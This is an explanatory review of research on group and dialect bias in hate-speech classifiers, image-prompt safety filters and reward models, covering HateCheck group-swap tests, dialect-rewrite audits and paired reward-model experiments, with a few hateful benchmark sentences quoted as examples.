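| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |

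The two BERT models have the same architecture but different weaknesses, which suggests that the training data explains the difference. Röttger and colleagues counted text labeled "offensive" in the first collection as not hateful. If annotators usually gave abuse of women that label, the model trained on that collection would have learned that such abuse isn't hateful. Röttger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

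SiftNinja treats the groups fairly evenly, but mostly because it missed 91% of all the hateful sentences in HateCheck.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used the same method on a much larger scale in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They combined 125 group names with stock phrases into more than 1.3 million sentences and ran them through seven systems, including OpenAI's moderation service, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For the same hateful phrases, the average score was 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.77 for gender and 0.58 for class. Some of these gaps are probably intended, since hate policies usually protect race but not class. The list of names also mixes neutral terms with slurs, which can raise a score on their own, so the high average for gender doesn't show how the systems treat the plain word "women".

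Scores varied between groups, and for the general-purpose language models, so did the score at which the verdict changed to "hate speech". Two sentences with equal scores could therefore get different verdicts.

### Four language models in 2026

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They prompted each model for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.953 to 0.966, which would normally justify using any of them as a hate classifier.

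To compare groups, Wang and Song kept only the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups with the same correct label. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. They then calculated each group's excess error:

$$\text{excess}(g) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big( m_t(g) - \overline{m}_t \big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of templates, and $m_t(g)$ is 1 if the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\overline{m}_t$ is the average error on the same template for the other six groups. Wang and Song calculated the excess separately for hateful and harmless templates.

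Suppose there are four hateful templates, and a model makes these mistakes:

| Template | Missed for women | Missed for the other six groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 of 6 | 1 − 0 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 of 6 | 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 of 6 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 4 | No | 3 of 6 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 |

The differences add up to 1.33, so the excess error for women is 1.33 / 4 = 0.33, or 33 percentage points. Template 3 adds nothing because the model misses it for every group. Since every group appears in every template, the excess error also equals the miss rate for women (3 of 4, or 75%) minus the miss rate for the others (10 of 24, or 42%). The excess errors of the seven groups always add up to zero, so a large excess for one group slightly lowers the excess errors of the others.

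Hy4 missed hateful statements about women at a rate 8.3 points above its average for the other groups (95% interval 5.4 to 11.2). The excess was 4.4 points for DeepSeek (2.3 to 6.6) and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax's 0.6 was indistinguishable from zero. The only other clear excess was Hy4's 2.9 points for immigrants. Hy4 missed 32 of the hateful statements about women, or about 10%, so its average miss rate for the other groups must have been below 2%. The misses included plain statements such as "Women are just so sickening."

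Wang and Song then compared the reasons the models gave. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, describing it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful, citing "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". Wang and Song searched the reasons for set phrases to count the missed templates with this contrast. A template counted if the reason for the miss treated the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while the reason for a correct answer on the same template cited a protected group. This was true of 22 of 30 missed templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

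The contrast comes partly from how the comparison was made. A model that answers "not hateful" has to give some reason, and an obvious one is that the sentence doesn't target a group. Hy4 gave this kind of reason for 60% of the statements about immigrants that it missed, not far below the 73% for women. One of the search phrases also includes the word "woman", with no counterpart for the other groups. The reasons help show how a model justifies a miss, but they are weaker evidence that it has a special rule for women.

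Some of the swaps may also change more than the group named. English speakers often use "woman" just to refer to a person, so "I really am just going to murder that woman" could be a threat against someone whose sex is irrelevant. "That trans person" draws more attention to the trait. HateCheck's annotators accepted both versions as hateful, but a model could reasonably treat them differently. This difference doesn't justify the misses on statements about women in general, such as the "sickening" one.

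Wang and Song also tested whether the gap arose because the models lacked a definition of hate speech. They added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, so the gap didn't close. Neither change was statistically significant, but the interval for DeepSeek's change includes a fall of up to 4.1 points, so the definition may have helped that model considerably.

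The definition made Hy4 worse for immigrants. Its excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 statements it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition doesn't list immigrants. The definition does list national or ethnic origin, the category under which HateCheck includes immigrants. A platform that pastes its policy into a prompt could therefore reduce protection for any group the policy doesn't name.

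### Reclaimed slurs

By contrast, most of the apparent gaps in false positives shrank towards zero on the 96 harmless templates that all seven groups share. On HateCheck as a whole, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), or three or four sentences.

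The difference comes largely from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. They account for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives on statements about Black people. HateCheck has 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, all involving Black people, gay people or women. Röttger and colleagues chose these groups because of concerns raised in their interviews. The dataset has none about Muslims, immigrants, disabled people or trans people, so a classifier that flags reclaimed slurs will look biased against the three groups that have them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

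The larger gap is mostly an artefact of which sentences the benchmark includes if the question is whether naming Black people raises the score of a harmless sentence. But a reclaimed slur is also a sign of the writer's group, and the errors are a real burden for people who use these words.

The overall false positive rate for harmless statements about Black people depends on how often those statements contain reclaimed slurs. GLM flagged 8 of the 19 sentences with a reclaimed slur (42%) and 5 of the 106 other harmless statements (5%). Reclaimed slurs appear in 15% of the benchmark's harmless statements about Black people, a share that reflects its design rather than how people write. If they appeared in 3% of harmless posts and the two flag rates stayed the same, the overall false positive rate would be 5.8% instead of 10.4%.

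Other studies have found the problem in more than one model. Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective API wrongly flagged all 19 sentences with the slur reclaimed by Black speakers, and all 32 with either form of a slur reclaimed by gay people. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports that every model tested wrongly flagged most posts with reclaimed slurs. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), two toxicity classifiers flagged 8% and 31% of harmless examples of queer slang. Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, along with some other slang terms.

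Harmless uses of a slur are often hard to identify in real posts. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about 100 texts for each of three slurs that their communities have reclaimed. Agreement within each community was very low, between 0.06 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two of the three slurs, Perspective API's scores matched the annotators' answers better when the annotators assumed that an outsider had written the text. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through AI research networks, so the figures may not represent their communities. Even so, HateCheck's near-perfect agreement is clearly due in part to its invented sentences, which the researchers wrote to be unambiguous.

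### How far the results carry

Template results can depend heavily on wording. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) made small changes to templates that kept a similar meaning, and the measured bias moved in different directions on four language tasks. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that natural paraphrases roughly halved the measured separation between demographic groups, although it studied representations inside language models rather than harm scores. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that the effect of a swap varied more in sentences from an existing hate speech dataset than in Dixon and colleagues' templates. HateCheck's sentences average fewer than nine words, and Wang and Song's intervals don't account for how different real posts are, so the 8.3-point excess could be much smaller or larger on a real platform.

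The models' stated reasons may also not be the causes of their answers. In one example from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the probability that GPT-4o would pick a particular person rose from 8% to 95% when the researchers removed information about identity, yet its explanations never mentioned identity as an influence. Wang and Song accept this limitation and treat the reasons only as the criteria that a model presents to its users. The stated reasons are enough for judging what a human moderator would read, but a developer couldn't rely on them to find the source of the gap.

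All four models come from Chinese providers, and Wang and Song tested them on an English benchmark that reflects Western law. One of the BERT classifiers had a larger gap years earlier, so the gap isn't unique to Chinese models. Wang and Song conclude from the gap's persistence that the weakness is structural. The evidence for that is thin, because MiniMax had almost no gap and the other BERT classifier did worst on disabled people.

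## Experiments that rewrite a text in another dialect

Researchers rewrite texts in another dialect, keeping the meaning fixed, to learn how a classifier treats the people who write them. Swapping the group named in a text instead shows how the classifier treats the people the text is about. In a dialect experiment, researchers start with texts already labelled harmful or harmless, rewrite each one, and compare the classifier's error rates on the original and rewritten versions. They give each rewrite the label of its original, so the comparison depends on the assumption that the two versions mean the same thing.

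*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a public toxicity model, on 10,000 tweets in probable AAE and 10,000 in probable SAE, without pairing them. The average scores were 0.28 and 0.15. Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless when calculating false positive rates, but acknowledged that some could be toxic. As in the earlier Twitter studies, part of the gap could reflect real differences in what the tweets contained, a problem that comparing two versions of the same text helps avoid.

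### How researchers make the rewrites

The most natural rewrites come from people, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025) tested language models on 60 language varieties but used a human speaker for only one. A person from Dhaka read Bengali sentences and recorded them in casual speech. Software then transcribed the recordings, so any transcription errors became part of the dialect text.

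Rule-based systems are a cheaper way to rewrite text. Faisal and colleagues used one called Multi-VALUE, which has rules for 189 linguistic features found across 50 dialects, to produce their versions in ten English dialects. The researcher knows exactly what changed in each sentence, but the result may not resemble anything a speaker of the dialect would write.

The third method is to show a language model a few examples of a dialect and ask it to rewrite a text in that dialect. This produces more fluent text, but the model may change more than the dialect. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, used Llama-3-8B to rewrite 3,000 statements in five varieties of English. Native speakers on the team checked random samples and judged that the meaning was preserved. But in one of the paper's examples, the British version turns a hateful statement about shooting children into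 a suggestion that they need a "bashing". The classifier's label changed to "not hateful", possibly because the wording was softer.

Synthetic dialect is an imperfect substitute for real dialect text, even when it preserves the original meaning. *FuzzE* (Rios, 2020) introduced an early tool for estimating a classifier's fairness towards AAE from a dataset written only in SAE. Its estimates correlated only moderately with those from real AAE text.

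### An audit of three filters in five dialects

The audit by Kim and colleagues, which supplied the opening example of the unmade bed, is the most detailed of these experiments on harm classifiers. It starts from 4,616 SAE prompts for image generators. For 2,400 of these, GPT-5.4 expanded short photo captions into harmless descriptions of things such as food, animals and landscapes. The other 2,216 come from a benchmark of risky prompts. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, for a total of 23,080 rewrites.

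The team ran all the prompts through three text filters. The first, NSFW-T, is a small classifier trained on labelled text. The second, LatentGuard, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmful concepts. The third is OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows each filter's error rates in percent.

| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful missed | LatentGuard: harmless flagged | LatentGuard: harmful missed | OpenAI: harmful missed |
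|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6 | 28.4 | 3.8 | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 54.8 | 71.8 |
| Singaporean English | 21.3 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| Indian English | 15.7 | 30.6 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0 | 26.8 | 6.5 | 58.3 | 74.6 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate doubled for AAE and nearly tripled for Chicano English. It barely changed for Indian English and fell by half for Jamaican English, so the filter doesn't penalise every departure from SAE.

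The AAE and Chicano English results also seem to reflect different faults. In AAE, the false positive rate rose by 16.8 points and the share of harmful prompts missed fell by 16.5. The filter separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, but it gave both kinds higher scores. A higher threshold for AAE would correct much of that, if the developer could tell which prompts were in AAE. In Chicano English, the false positive rate rose by 28.2 points while the share of harmful prompts missed fell by only 4.5, so the filter was much worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts.

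Kim and colleagues say that LatentGuard "over-flags" toxic prompts in dialect, which is an odd description because the filter is meant to flag toxic prompts. LatentGuard caught 52% of the harmful prompts in AAE and 37% in SAE, so by that measure AAE speakers get more protection. The disadvantage for them is that it also flagged 8.1% of the harmless prompts in AAE, compared with 3.8% in SAE.

OpenAI's service erred in the opposite direction. Its miss rate on harmful prompts was about 3 percentage points higher in AAE than in SAE, a difference of roughly 70 prompts out of 2,216. It also missed more in Jamaican English, Chicano English and Singaporean English, while the change for Indian English was too small to distinguish from chance. The miss rate was high in every dialect, partly because more than a third of the benchmark's "toxic" prompts involve logos, cartoon characters, political figures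 or political metaphors, which OpenAI's harm categories mostly don't seem to cover.

The service flagged at most 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any dialect, so an audit that reported only false positives would have found nothing wrong with it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports a similar problem from tests of five open systems in eleven languages. The language that a system reads worst can appear the most fairly treated if only false positives are counted.

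Taken together, the filters are both more restrictive and less protective for dialect speakers, as the audit's summary says, but no single filter had a statistically significant increase in both kinds of error for any dialect. The effect on a speaker of AAE would depend on which filter a company had installed.

The team repeated the OpenAI test in two other languages. The service flagged 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. In Arabic, it flagged 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False positives didn't change significantly in either language.

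### What the typo control rules out

A filter trained mostly on SAE might react badly to any unfamiliar text, in which case the results would say little about dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues made a third version of each prompt by adding random typos to the SAE original. They measured distance with CLIP, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts are close together. For each rewrite, a search procedure adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled prompt was as far from the original as the rewrite was. The team repeated this with five random sets of typos and then calculated

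$$\text{bias gap} = \Delta_{\text{dialect}} - \Delta_{\text{typo}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in an error or detection rate compared with SAE.

Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain why NSFW-T produces more false positives on AAE prompts. Typos raised its false positive rate by 0.03 points, while AAE raised it by 16.79, which leaves a bias gap of 16.76. One prompt describing a boy doing a jump on a skateboard scored 0.05 in SAE, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

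The typo control weakens some of the other results. Typos alone lowered the share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught by 1.2 points, more than a third of the 3.1-point drop for AAE. For Jamaican English, they account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points. Typos also explain most of LatentGuard's extra false positives in AAE (3.1 of 4.3 points). In these cases, a good part of the gap comes from a general weakness with unusual text, though it still affects dialect speakers.

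Equal distance in CLIP doesn't guarantee that two texts are equally unusual for a different model, such as NSFW-T. More importantly, typos add no new words and don't make a prompt sound casual. The AAE version of the skateboard prompt has the boy "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". In a Chicano English rewrite that raised the score from 0.15 to 0.93, a train's lights are "all glowing and stuff". Plenty of SAE speakers also talk this way. The higher scores may come from informality or individual words, and the typo control can't separate these from dialect. Asking GPT-5.4 to rewrite the same prompts in casual SAE would have been a useful additional control.

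### Whether the meaning survived

To check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, Kim and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate each one back into SAE, then compared the result with the original using automated scorers. OpenAI's moderation service gave both versions the same verdict in 98.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how harmful the resulting image would be, and its ratings on a five-point scale were identical in 94.9% of cases. A third model classified 98.5% of the pairs as having the same content.

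This is good evidence that the rewrites describe the same scenes. It is weaker evidence that they keep the same tone, because a translator working back into SAE will tend to remove slang that the first translator added. For example, the second translator can turn "a sick jump trick" back into "a jump trick", and the check would then not detect the added slang.

CLIP similarity scores raise doubts about whether the rewrites in Chicano English, the dialect with the largest gap, preserved the original content. On a scale where 1 means identical, harmless prompts in this dialect had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 for two unrelated SAE prompts from the same category, such as two about food. CLIP may process dialect poorly, so the score doesn't prove that the content changed. But the rewrites evidently changed a lot of the text, and the 28-point gap shouldn't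 be attributed to a few grammatical features.

The generated images provide a separate check on whether the rewrites made the scenes more violent or sexual. Kim and colleagues ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, with no safety guardrail and with the same random starting point for both versions of a prompt. Two image classifiers then scored the pictures for harmful content. Rewriting harmless prompts in AAE changed the average scores by less than half a point, on scales of 100 and 500. The largest change for any dialect was 1.9 points. Dialect therefore had little effect on the image generator, and most of the unequal treatment came from the components that process text.

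One of those components, PromptGuard, works inside the generator by adding a learned safety instruction to the prompt's internal representation. It made the picture depart noticeably from the request for 20% of harmless prompts in SAE, 44% in AAE, and 40% in Indian English, which the text filters had treated much like SAE. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from harmful concepts, did so for fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in every dialect. The measure is a drop in CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the prompt. A change of style or layout can also lower that score, and no person checked the pictures.

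### Grammar, slang and stereotypes

Whether slang belongs in a dialect test depends on the test's purpose. A platform that wants to know how often it will wrongly flag posts by AAE speakers needs texts with the words those speakers use, including swear words. A developer looking for the cause of the errors needs to vary words and grammar separately.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained two classifiers on the Twitter collections that earlier researchers had examined for dialect bias. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 African American English (AAE) tweets with milder words of similar meaning. This cut the share classified as hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30%. Particular kinds of AAE grammar seemed to matter little. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice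 in Bias*, broadly confirmed the result for swear words, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements.

But word choice probably doesn't explain everything. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) controlled statistically for grammar, types of word and overall meaning instead of rewriting texts. Most of the six scoring methods still showed bias against AAE expressions.

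The amount of slang a language model adds matters if filters react strongly to slang. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared AAE from three models with human interviews and tweets. About 5% of sentences in the human interviews contained negative concord, as in "I don't never have no problems", compared with 0.2% when GPT-4o-mini was asked to imitate such an interview. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did in tweets. The models also often mentioned poverty, gangs and absent fathers in their invented interviews.

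The distorted grammar is a bigger problem here than the invented life stories, since a model rewriting a caption about pizza has little room to invent a life story. Grammatical errors could bias a test in either direction. Too much "ain't" might exaggerate a filter's reaction to the dialect, while too little negative concord might hide it. GPT-5.4 is much newer than these three models and may write better AAE, but Kim and colleagues had no native speakers write or check their prompts, and they don't claim that the prompts represent any community. A model can't easily do that checking either. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) argues that a model must recognise the dialect's grammatical features to handle it properly. A model that misses those features can't judge whether a rewrite uses them correctly.

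The audit therefore measures how filters treat GPT-5.4's version of each dialect. Its finding that filters over-flag AAE agrees with the results of Sap, Davidson and their colleagues, who studied tweets by real people but did not hold meaning fixed. This agreement makes a real gap likely, but does not establish that it is exactly 17 points. The audit offers no similar evidence from natural text for its Chicano English result.

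### Language models as toxicity judges

Faisal and colleagues tested whether language models judge toxicity equally well across dialects. They took statements that people had rated for toxicity and produced versions in ten groups of related languages and dialects. The published study covers five models, and the 2024 version gives detailed results for three small ones, Aya-23, Phi-3 and a reduced version of Mistral NeMo. With the ratings sorted into three levels, NeMo matched the human level for 63.5% of statements in standard English and 59.4% in AAE. Aya-23 also dropped by 4.1 percentage points, from 61.2% to 57.1%.

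To summarise results like these, they define dialectal consistency as

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\text{Acc}_{\text{standard}} - \text{Acc}_{i}\big|$$

where $m$ is the number of dialects and $\text{Acc}_i$ is the accuracy in dialect $i$. NeMo's accuracy in the ten English dialects differed from its accuracy in standard English by 3.9 points on average, so its consistency in English is 96.1%.

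A model can score high on consistency while often disagreeing with human ratings. Aya-23 scored 99.0% for consistency in Finnish, but it matched the human ratings for only about 45% of statements in both standard Finnish and the dialects. The consistency measure also ignores the direction of mistakes, so a model that underrated toxicity in the standard variety and overrated it equally often in a dialect would score 100%. Agreement with human ratings was the weakest result in both versions of the study, and averaged 49% across the three small models.

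### Dialect and stated identity

A model can infer a writer's group from dialect or from an explicit mention. Malik and colleagues compared the two by giving four language models each statement on its own, with an introduction such as "The Jamaican person said", and rewritten in dialect. They counted how often a model changed its verdict on whether the statement was hateful.

| Model | African American, stated | African American, dialect | British, stated | British, dialect |
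|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

In every model but the smallest, rewriting a text in another dialect changed more verdicts than adding an introduction that stated an identity. The 2025 version of the study reports the same pattern. But in three of the four models, the British rewrites changed more verdicts than the African American ones, so the figures can't be read as a measure of prejudice against marginalised groups. Some verdicts would change simply because rewriting a sentence changes many of its words, while adding an introduction leaves it intact.

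Failed rewrites may also have inflated the dialect figures. Llama-3-8B returned a refusal instead of a rewrite 372 times, an average of 74 per dialect. GPT-4-turbo classified about 256 of the African American rewrites differently from the originals. If the refusals stayed in the test and mostly replaced hateful statements, "harmless" would have been the correct label for them. They could then account for more than a quarter of those 256 changes.

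Chatbot refusals seem at first to show the reverse pattern. In the experiment by Haq and Saldías, a stated Black identity raised refusals by 7.5 points compared with a stated white identity, while AAE nearly eliminated them. The increase came entirely from Gemma, because Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect weakens a model's safety behaviour, but their raw counts suggest a simpler explanation.

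Each condition had about 2,200 prompts. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were "soft", meaning that it failed to do the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, but cited no policy. Gemma gave 95 soft refusals to plain SAE requests with no stated identity, slightly more (116) to AAE requests, and 630 when the user claimed to be Black. Users who said they were white or Singaporean got 848 in total, or about 424 per group, so adding any personal introduction made soft refusals much more likely. The roughly 200 extra soft refusals for users who said they were Black are still a real difference between groups, but the low count for AAE mostly reflects the lack of an introduction in those requests.

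The dialect also appeared in only one line of instruction. The text that Gemma had to complete was always standard English from Wikipedia, so the experiment shows little about how a model would treat a request written entirely in AAE.

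## Paired-text experiments on reward models

A paired test of a reward model can change either the prompt or the answer. Changing only the answer matches preference training, which compares answers to the same prompt. If the prompt changes, the score gap may also include an offset between prompts that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. The main studies of dialect used both kinds of test, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

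### Seventeen models on a translated benchmark

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models that performed well on RewardBench. Twelve of them output a score directly. The other five are chatbots trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Their scores come from the formula

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

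where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the version before DPO. An answer gets a high score if the training made it more likely.

Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The team used GPT-4o to find and remove items containing code, because a dialect rewrite could break a program, and this left 1,843 of the 2,985 items. They turned the rest into AAE with two sets of ten rules, one for grammar and one for spelling. In earlier work, AAE speakers had accepted the output of each grammar rule at least 91.4% of the time, and had rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

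Those naturalness ratings were for social media posts, and the rules probably do worse on a chatbot's formal prose. One translated refusal includes the phrase "healthy wase to manned any negative feelings". When scored by the dialect model from the Twitter studies, the translated answers had an average AAE score of 0.10, only slightly above the originals' 0.06 and well below the 0.39 for AAE written by people.

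The first test measured accuracy, meaning how often a model scored the better answer above the worse one. The team translated the prompt and both answers and assumed that people's preferences would stay the same. In SAE, accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%. All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Both answers in each comparison share a prompt, so a difference in scores between prompts can't explain the drop.

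Uneven translation might explain some of the drop in accuracy on AAE. For the prompt "Divide 45 by 9", translation turned the better answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" but left the worse answer, "22.5", unchanged because it contained no words. One model ranked the two answers correctly in SAE but not in AAE. Another model scored the answer "1234" above a refusal when the translated prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, and again the translation rules had changed only the better answer, the refusal. When only the better answer changes, a model that marks down dialect, or merely garbled spelling, will make more mistakes even if it understands the content equally well.

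The second test compared the scores of SAE and AAE versions of the same answers. The SAE versions scored higher on average in all 17 models, with a Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. If d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, as is common for paired data, and the differences are roughly normally distributed, the SAE version would score higher about 67% of the time in the model with the smallest d and 85% in the model with the largest. These effect sizes don't match those from the tests that kept the prompt fixed, so Mire and colleagues appear to have translated the prompts as well. Part of the gap could therefore come from the change in prompt.

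The third test avoids that problem by having each model score an SAE answer and an AAE version of it for the same prompt. All 17 models scored the SAE answer higher, both when the prompt was in SAE (d from 0.39 to 0.96, average 0.62) and when it was in AAE (d from 0.34 to 0.85, average 0.57). The dialect of the prompt therefore made little difference. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for answering in SAE whichever dialect the user wrote in.

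Whether a preference for SAE answers is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of AAE rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than an SAE one, so the preference is defensible as a default. It is much harder to defend when a user asks for dialogue or song lyrics in AAE, because the model would then give lower scores to what the user requested.

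### The human-written pairs

Mire and colleagues used 2,365 human-written pairs to test how reward models treat AAE as people write it, which the translated benchmark can't show. In 2,019 of the pairs, an AAE tweet is matched with an SAE version. The other 346 come from other online sources and transcribed speech. None of the texts answers a prompt, so the team left the prompt empty and entered each text as the answer.

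Six models scored the SAE versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAE. The three largest gaps in favour of AAE all came from DPO models. A DPO score adds up contributions from every token, so a difference in length between the tweets and their rewrites could affect it, but the study didn't test this.

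The team also checked whether the models gave lower scores to texts with more signs of AAE. Nine of the 17 models did, and the other eight gave those texts higher scores. This comparison is weaker than the paired one because the texts also differ in topic.

There are two plausible reasons why the human-written pairs gave such different results. The translated answers contain strange spellings that no speaker would use, so the models may have reacted to errors rather than to AAE. A typo control, like the one in the audit of image-prompt filters, would have helped to separate the effect of errors from the effect of dialect. Alternatively, the human-written test may be misleading, because reward models learn from answers to real prompts and their scores for a tweet with no prompt may mean little. Mire and colleagues favour the second explanation and acknowledge that the empty prompts are a limitation,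 but their study can't rule out the first.

### Ten models on reasoning problems

Yang tested ten other reward models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem comes in an SAE and an AAE version with the same correct answer. For problem $i$, the gap is

$$\Delta r_i = r(x_i^{\text{SAE}}, y_i) - r(x_i^{\text{AAE}}, y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the problem and $y_i$ the answer. A positive gap means that the answer scored higher when the problem was in SAE.

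The average gap was statistically significant in eight models, favouring SAE in five, by up to 0.48 points, and AAE in three, by up to 0.22. The direction also changed with the task. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was +0.43 for algorithm problems, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The mathematics gap was not significant, and no task had a Cohen's d above 0.25 in either direction.

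The task averages are hard to interpret because the ten models use very different scales. In another of Yang's tests, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.06 points for one model and 3.97 for another. A simple average mostly reflects the models with the widest scales. A gap of 0.01 points in a model with a narrow scale may matter as much as a far larger gap in a model with a wide one.

Yang fairly describes the dialect preferences as incoherent, but an undetermined offset could produce this kind of pattern. Two models from the research institute Ai2 start from different versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the raw pretrained version favoured SAE by 0.41 points, while the one built on the version trained to follow instructions favoured AAE by 0.19. If the gaps come from an offset, the choice of starting version could easily determine their sign.

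The gaps could also have a more worrying cause. A model that interprets AAE problems less accurately might fail to identify a correct answer and give it a lower score. Yang scored only correct answers, so the two explanations can't be separated. Scoring a wrong answer to each problem as well would help, because an offset would shift both scores by the same amount, whereas less accurate interpretation would bring them closer together.

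Yang also had the reward models score single tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads, as answers to the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Yang compared tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with tokens that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The tokens found only in AAE scored higher in nine of the ten models, with an average d of 0.24. The average d across all five dialects in the study was 0.27.

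The prompt is fixed, but this isn't a paired test because "lil" and "Calculate" don't mean the same thing. "Calculate" and "regardless" are also poor answers to the question, and tokens from informal texts might score higher because they include more words for things people like. The significance tests are weak evidence because they treat hundreds of thousands of scores as independent, although the same word can appear in the lists for several of the seven tokenizers.

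### Why the two studies seem to clash

Mire and colleagues found a consistent preference for SAE in the translated benchmark, while Yang found small gaps in both directions. The table groups their tests by what changed between the two versions of each text.

| Test | Prompt | Answer | Could an offset between prompts affect the gap? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, accuracy | Same for both answers | Better against worse | No | All 17 models less accurate in AAE |
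| Mire and colleagues, translated answers | Apparently changes | Changes | Yes | All 17 favour SAE |
| Mire and colleagues, fixed prompt | Fixed | Changes | No | All 17 favour SAE |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written pairs | Empty | Changes | No | 6 favour SAE, 9 AAE, 2 neither |
| Yang, reasoning problems | Changes | Fixed | Yes | 5 favour SAE, 3 AAE, 2 neither |
| Yang, single tokens | Fixed | Changes, as does the meaning | No | 9 of 10 favour AAE |

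A single model can produce results that look contradictory. Suppose that a reward model takes 1 point off any answer in AAE and adds 1.5 points to every answer when the prompt is in AAE. An answer that deserves 5 points would get these scores:

| | SAE answer | AAE answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAE prompt | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AAE prompt | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Changing only the answer gives a gap of 1 point in favour of SAE. Changing only the prompt gives a gap of 1.5 points in favour of AAE, and changing both gives a gap of 0.5 points in favour of AAE. If the 1.5-point bonus were a penalty of the same size, the first gap would stay the same, but the other two would become 1.5 and 2.5 points in favour of SAE. Both versions of the model rank the answers to every prompt in the same order.

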